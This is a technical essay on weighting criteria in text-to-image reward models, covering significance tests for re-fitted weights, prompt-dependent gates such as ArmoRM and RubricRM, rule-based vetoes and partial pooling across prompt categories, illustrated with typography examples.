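Even 200 independent pairs give only a rough estimate of accuracy. At an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 58% to 72%. The difference between two separate accuracies of this kind would have a standard error of 4.8 points, so an improvement of 6 points could well be chance.

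Testing both sets of weights on the same pairs is more precise, because the pairs on which they agree cancel out. Suppose they disagree on 30 of the 200 pairs, with the new weights right on 21 and the old ones on 9. The improvement is again 6 points, but its standard error is now 2.7. Under McNemar's test, which Daumé also used, the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9 is 4.3%. If one of the 21 had gone the other way, it would have been 9.9%, so a result from 200 pairs can depend on a single choice. The 470 or so test pairs estimated earlier are a better target, so testing a re-fit takes more pairs than fitting it.

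The same test should include equal weights and the source weights with a single lettering multiplier. If the multiplier does as well as twenty new weights, it is safer because it is less likely to overfit the sample.

Re-fitting weights on posters can make the ranking of other images worse. A larger spelling weight should hardly affect prompts that ask for no words, but lower weights on lighting or texture affect nearly every image. In the earlier example of conflicts between lettering and richness, weights fitted only on posters would rank about 45% of the general pairs correctly, compared with 55% for weights fitted on general pairs.

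Existing test sets are large enough to measure a loss of accuracy on general pairs. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1 point. Scoring them requires 80,000 answers from the judge, which takes 40 to 80 minutes at the speed Kao and colleagues report. The scores can be reused for every later re-fit, because the criteria and the judge stay the same and only the weights change. If accuracy on general pairs falls, the program has to keep the old weights for general prompts, and it needs a way to tell them apart from in-domain prompts.

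## Can the weights depend on the prompt?

If fitting the weights to posters makes the ranking of portraits worse, a reward model can keep both sets of weights and use the prompt to choose between them. The general form is

R = w₁(x)s₁ + w₂(x)s₂ + … + wₙ(x)sₙ

where x is the prompt. Each weight is now a function of the prompt, and the component that computes it is called a gate. Both images in a pair come from the same prompt and so get the same weights, which means the Bradley–Terry probability still depends only on the score differences.

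Suppose one prompt asks for the concert poster and another asks for a portrait of a singer outside a club, with the club's name on a sign. Each prompt yields a lavish image A with a misspelling and a duller image B without one, and the score differences between A and B are the same for both prompts. The numbers are invented.

| Criterion | Score of A minus score of B | Weight for the portrait | Weight for the poster |
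|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and texture are rich and realistic | +0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| The main subject is recognisable | +0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The spelling of the requested text is correct | −0.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

For the portrait, the sum is 0.55 and the model predicts that 63% of people will choose the lavish image. For the poster, the sum is −0.64 and the prediction is 35%. Fixed weights would give both pairs the same prediction.

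The simplest gate is a switch t(x), equal to 1 for typographic prompts and 0 for all others, with

w(x) = a + b × t(x)

for each criterion. In the example, spelling has a = 0.4 and b = 1.2. Fitting this gate is still a logistic regression, with the products t × d as extra inputs next to the score differences d. Each b measures how much a weight changes between general and typographic prompts, so the fit also tests whether the weights shift at all.

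### A gate learned from preferences

Learned gates of this kind come from work on language models. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that scores a written answer on 19 objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The paper argues that fixed weights are too rigid because safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe answer, but hardly matters for a maths problem.

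They started from a version of the language model Llama-3 8B that was already a reward model, and froze it. On top of it they fitted a linear layer that predicts the 19 scores, using ratings from eight datasets. The gate is a separate neural network with three hidden layers. It takes the language model's internal representation of the prompt and produces 19 numbers, which a softmax converts into weights:

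wⱼ = e^(gⱼ) / (e^(g₁) + … + e^(g₁₉))

With three objectives and gate outputs of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. In the last stage, the Bradley–Terry loss adjusts only the gate and one overall multiplier, using nearly a million preference pairs. The preferences therefore change how the scores are weighted but not the scores themselves, as in AutoRubric-T2I.

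The softmax allows only positive weights. Most of the objectives correlated with verbosity, so any mix of them would have favoured long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues removed this correlation by subtracting a suitable multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores. An image reward with this kind of gate would have the same problem with pixel art, because it could bring the weight on realistic detail close to zero but could not penalise that detail.

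Nobody has published ArmoRM's gain over fixed weights. The nearest comparison is with the reward model it started from, which gives a single score.

| RewardBench category | Single score | ArmoRM with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

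The gain of 5.4 points combines the effects of the 19 objectives, the additional data and the gate. A run with the same 19 scores and one fixed set of weights would have separated the gate's effect from the other two. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) reuses the gate in a model that predicts a distribution for each score. It notes that fixed weights would also work there, but reports no such run. It cites the HelpSteer2 reward models as an example of predefined weights. They score 86.3 with 70 billion parameters and 89.3 with 340 billion, so ArmoRM does well for its 8 billion. But their training data were different too, so the comparison gives little evidence about the gate's effect.

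### Image rewards that adapt their criteria

*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MPS, an image reward model that takes the aspect to judge as an extra input. Annotators compared 918,315 pairs of images on aesthetics, quality of detail, agreement with the prompt, and overall. MPS represents each aspect with a short list of words, such as "light", "color" and "clarity" for aesthetics. It measures how similar each word of the prompt is to these words and masks the unrelated prompt words, so that it scores the image against the relevant part of the prompt.

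MPS users have to name the aspect, and lettering isn't one of the four. MPS could supply some of the scores for a weighted sum, but it doesn't determine how much weight each score should get for a given prompt.

*DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the model choose the aspects itself. The paper gives the example that people may care most about readable text and layout in a design task, but about expression and emotional tone in a storytelling picture. For each pair of images, an annotator wrote five criteria, and other annotators revised the list until three in a row wanted no changes. Annotators then compared the images on each criterion and overall. The model learned to write such criteria and to predict people's choices under them.

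DyCoRM predicts the overall choice directly and produces no weights. However, its 23,378 image pairs have both an overall verdict and verdicts on individual criteria, the kind of data needed to fit prompt-dependent weights. Because the criteria differ from pair to pair, somebody would first have to group them under common headings such as readability.

RubricRM, a reward model from August 2026, sets weights for each prompt (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *RubricRM*). It takes a prompt and two images, writes roughly four criteria with weights that add up to 100%, scores both images from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and compares the weighted sums. The researchers trained it on 31,835 preference pairs, for which Gemini 3.1 Pro had written example criteria, weights and scores.

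The example weights differ only modestly between types of criteria. Text rendering criteria have an average weight of 32%, compared with 27% for style, 26% for visual quality and 24% for lighting and atmosphere. With about four criteria per prompt, an equal share would be roughly 26%. Most of the adaptation to the prompt comes from which criteria are included. Text rendering makes up 1.9% of criteria, so about 7.5% of prompts have such a criterion if none has two, which is close to the 6.5% of prompts that involve text. Text rendering therefore seems to get about a third of the weight when the prompt calls for text and none otherwise.

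It is unclear whether a third is the right amount. Kan and colleagues showed Gemini which image the person had chosen before it generated the weights, and discarded any example whose weighted sums contradicted that choice. Each set of weights is therefore a plausible explanation of one decision, whereas a regression fits one set to many decisions. The later reinforcement learning improved only the scoring and kept the criteria and weights fixed.

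RubricRM's larger version agrees with people on 72.0% of the image-generation pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. UnifiedReward-Flex, which adapts its assessment to the prompt without explicit weights, gets 69.2%, and UnifiedReward-Think, which has fixed criteria, gets 65.5%. This order suggests that adapting to the prompt helps, though the three models also had different training. In a better-controlled comparison, Kan and colleagues trained the same base model in two ways on the same pairs. The version trained only to predict the choices scored 66.4%, and the version that learned to write criteria first scored 70.3%. The researchers did not test the same criteria with equal weights.

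The weights also change when the model runs again on the same prompt. Across five runs with some randomness, the weights of matching criteria differed by an average of 0.10. Kan and colleagues consider this small, but it is about two fifths of a typical weight. With the score differences in the table above and weights of 0.40 on lighting, 0.25 on the subject and 0.35 on spelling, the correctly spelled poster leads by 0.02. If 0.10 moves from spelling to lighting, the misspelled poster leads by 0.10.

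### Rules that switch rewards on and off

Ban and colleagues used rules instead of a learned gate. Their checklist of unwanted additions makes sense only for some prompts, so they had Gemini-3.1-pro label each prompt once, before training, as strict, neutral or open. A request for a pixel-art spaceship with no background is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open because extra scenery would be welcome. The checklist has a weight of 1 on the 3,140 strict prompts and 0 on the rest. Every active part of the reward has a weight of 1, so the gate only switches parts on or off.

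A similar gate controls two detectors that the team added after finding garbled text and a drift towards photographs in its first trained model. The drift detector compares each new image with one from the original generator, and applies only if the prompt specifies a non-photographic style. The garbled-text detector uses only the new image. In the published examples, it applies to every image, whether or not the prompt calls for words.

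The detectors act as a one-sided veto. If p is an image's preference score, measured relative to the average, then an applicable fault changes it to

p − max(p, 0)

A garbled poster with a preference score of 1.2 drops to 0, and one with −0.5 stays at −0.5. An attractive poster with garbled text can therefore no longer score above average. Avoiding the fault adds no bonus, so the generator can't earn reward just by satisfying the detector. This reward isn't a weighted sum, because the value of an attractive picture depends on whether its text is clean.

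Ban and colleagues tested each choice by training FLUX.2-dev with and without it, once with their own preference score and once with PickScore. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the original generator.

| Change | Own score, Gemini judging | PickScore, Gemini judging | Own score, GPT-5.4 judging | PickScore, GPT-5.4 judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist of additions: all prompts → strict prompts only | 60.5 → 64.2 | 52.0 → 58.1 | 55.6 → 56.2 | 49.9 → 61.1 |
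| Detectors: all prompts → applicable prompts only | 55.9 → 63.5 | 57.0 → 57.1 | 50.0 → 56.7 | 55.2 → 58.5 |
| Detectors: added to the reward → used as a veto | 52.6 → 63.5 | 41.9 → 57.1 | 47.3 → 56.7 | 41.1 → 58.5 |

Gating, which restricts the checklist to strict prompts, helped in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 11.2 points. It also raised the win rate from 49.9% to 56.3% on 791 prompts from a different source. Each rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and each version had only one training run, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. It is also unclear what the ungated checklist did on open prompts, because Ban and colleagues describe the checklist for those prompts as empty.

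The veto made a larger difference than either gate in all four columns. How a fault enters the reward can matter as much as which prompts it counts on. But the version with the detectors won slightly less often overall than the version without them (63.5% against 64.2%). Clean text decided 9% of the wins for the version with detectors, compared with 3% for the version without.

For lettering, the most relevant gate is the one on the text-recognition reward in the Ideogram 4 runs. A program lists the words each prompt asks for, and a vision-language model transcribes the image without seeing the prompt, which prevents it from reporting the requested words merely because it expects them. Each requested phrase then scores

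0.5 × exact match + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × share of words found

The text reward has a weight of 1 if the prompt calls for text and 0 otherwise. A single wrong letter can lower this reward by more than half. If a poster shows "NIGHT OWLZ" instead of "NIGHT OWLS", the exact match is 0, the similarity is about 0.9 and the share of words found is 0.5, which gives a score of 0.37 instead of 1. The reward's contribution is unknown because no Ideogram run was done without it.

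### Criteria that lapse and checklists for each prompt

AutoRubric-T2I instructs its judge to pass any rule about something the prompt didn't request, so in effect its weights already depend on the prompt. The published weight on spelling therefore comes almost entirely from pairs whose prompts asked for text. Raising that weight from 0.4 to 1.6 for every prompt should not change how images are ranked when the prompt doesn't ask for text, such as a prompt for a mountain lake.

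This gate is either on or off. It can't give spelling less weight on the club sign than on the poster, because both prompts request words. It can also switch off a criterion that should stay on. Under one published rule, images should not contain watermarks or garbled text. If the prompt mentions neither, a judge that follows the instruction literally will pass an image with gibberish on a napkin. Kao and colleagues could avoid this by exempting rules about unwanted content from the instruction.

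Some methods go further and write new criteria for every prompt. In *RubricRL* (2025), GPT-o4-mini writes several sets of criteria for a prompt, picks the ten most important criteria from them, and marks each image 1 or 0 on each one. The reward is the unweighted average of these marks. *Lens* (2026) describes a similar training reward, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

Even when every criterion on such a checklist has equal weight, the weight on a broader quality such as lettering depends on the prompt. If three of the ten criteria for the concert poster concern the band's name, the date and the venue, lettering has 30% of the weight, while for a mountain lake it has none. But the share depends on how many details the prompt mentions, which isn't the same as how much they matter. A poster request with one title and a long description of the stage might produce only one criterion in ten on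 lettering, giving the title 10% of the weight.

Ban and colleagues publish a real example, the questions for the round YouTube logo with a channel name. One of the eight questions about requested content and one of the five about unwanted additions concern the name, so misspelling it lowers the first score by an eighth and the second by a fifth. The second penalty applies only because the gate labelled the prompt as strict.

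Checklists of this kind mostly cover what the prompt states, as Kao and colleagues point out about RubricRL. Few people ask for evenly spaced letters, though they may well reject a poster without them. Fitting a fixed list of criteria to people's choices can capture such a preference, so it makes sense to combine general criteria for typographic craft with prompt-specific ones for the requested words.

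### Unfamiliar and misread prompts

A gate can't learn how people judge posters from data without posters. With the simple switch, t is 0 in every pair, so the data don't determine b. An L1 penalty sets b to zero, and the gate then uses the general weights for posters. A neural network like ArmoRM's has no such default. Its weights for a poster would depend on which training prompts have internal representations similar to that of the poster prompt. If those prompts ask for book covers, the weights may be sensible, but if they ask for concert photographs, the weights will probably favour lighting over spelling.

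A gate would therefore need much the same in-domain sample for posters as a re-fit, but it could keep the old weights for everything else.

Making the weights depend on the prompt also adds parameters to fit. Switching between two sets of weights doubles AutoRubric-T2I's 20 weights to 40. ArmoRM's gate has about 6.3 million parameters, because Llama-3 8B represents the prompt as 4,096 numbers, and that is too many parameters for 256 pairs to determine. A small sample would be more useful if only a few weights could change with the prompt, such as those on spelling, typographic craft, realistic texture and requested style.

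A gate can misclassify a prompt even if its weights are right. Ban and colleagues labelled 400 prompts by hand to check their classifier. It agreed with them on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases, compared with 69.5% for always answering "not strict". The classifier missed 22 of the 122 strict prompts and wrongly called 20 others strict.

The earlier invented example can show the effect of such errors. In it, people chose correct lettering over richness 45% of the time on general prompts and 85% on typographic prompts, which made up 2.3% of the data. Suppose a gate for typographic prompts has the same error rates as Ban and colleagues' classifier.

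| Method | Accuracy on general pairs | Accuracy on typographic pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | 55.0% | 15.0% | 54.1% |
| Gate with errors | 54.3% | 72.4% | 54.7% |
| Perfect gate | 55.0% | 85.0% | 55.7% |

The imperfect gate is still far better on posters. Its false alarms lower accuracy on general prompts by less than a point, but general prompts are so common that this loss cancels about half the overall gain. If typographic prompts made up less than about 1.2% of the total, the gate would lower overall accuracy. In practice, a gate for lettering should make fewer errors than this, since many prompts put the requested words in quotation marks, whereas strictness is partly a matter of opinion. When the classifier is unsure, blending the two sets of weights in proportion to its confidence would also reduce the effect of its errors.

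RubricRM and DyCoRM use the images as well as the prompt to choose their criteria, so they can favour criteria on which the more striking image does well. A gate that depends only on the prompt avoids this problem because it sets the weights before the images are compared.

### Separate weights and partial pooling

A simpler alternative to a learned gate is to sort prompts into categories and fit separate weights for each. This works well for large categories, but typographic and stylised prompts split into many small ones. Kan and colleagues balanced RubricRM's training data to include more of the rare kinds, but logos still make up only 1.26% of the pairs, pixel art 1.36% and ink-wash painting 0.30%. A sample of 256 pairs with these proportions would contain about three logos.

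Partial pooling is a compromise between separate weights and one shared set. Each category has its own weight, but a penalty pulls it towards a shared value. The arithmetic is the same as for pulling new weights towards the source weights, except that the fit estimates both the shared value and λ, the strength of the pull, from all the categories together. λ is 1 divided by the variance of the true weights across categories. If the category estimates differ no more than expected by chance, λ becomes very large and all the categories get the same weight. If they differ a lot, λ is small and each category keeps roughly its own estimate.

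The next table applies this to the weight on spelling, for 5,000 pairs with RubricRM's proportions. It assumes that a quarter of the pairs in each category differ clearly in spelling, and that each of those pairs contributes an information of 0.2. It also assumes that the shared value is known and that the true weights vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. The last three columns give the typical error of the estimated weight.

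| Kind of lettering | Pairs | Separate weights | One shared weight | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 215 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Logos | 63 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Handwriting and calligraphy | 34 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Chinese text | 30 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Partial pooling has the smallest error in every row, while separate weights beat the shared weight only for English text. For a category with no pairs, partial pooling returns the shared weight, which is a safer default than a neural network's unpredictable output. The shared weight should come from similar categories, such as English lettering for Chinese lettering. Using portraits instead would bring back the original problem. With only four categories, the estimate of λ would be rough, so it would be sensible to check by cross-validation that pooling improves predictions.

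Categories also overlap. About 95% of RubricRM's training pairs have more than one label, and a watercolour poster is both typographic and stylised. Fitting separate weights for each category would require assigning the poster to one category or creating a new one for the combination. A gate can add a shift for lettering and a shift for watercolour to the shared weights, with a penalty on both shifts.

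For lettering, any of these methods has to beat a simpler option, which is a spelling criterion that has the same large weight for all prompts but doesn't apply when the prompt requests no text. The two approaches differ mainly on prompts where the words are incidental, such as the sign behind the singer. A gate probably helps more with style. Every image has some level of realistic detail, so a criterion that rewards it may still apply when the prompt asks for pixel art. Its weight therefore has to change with the prompt unless somebody rewrites the criterion.
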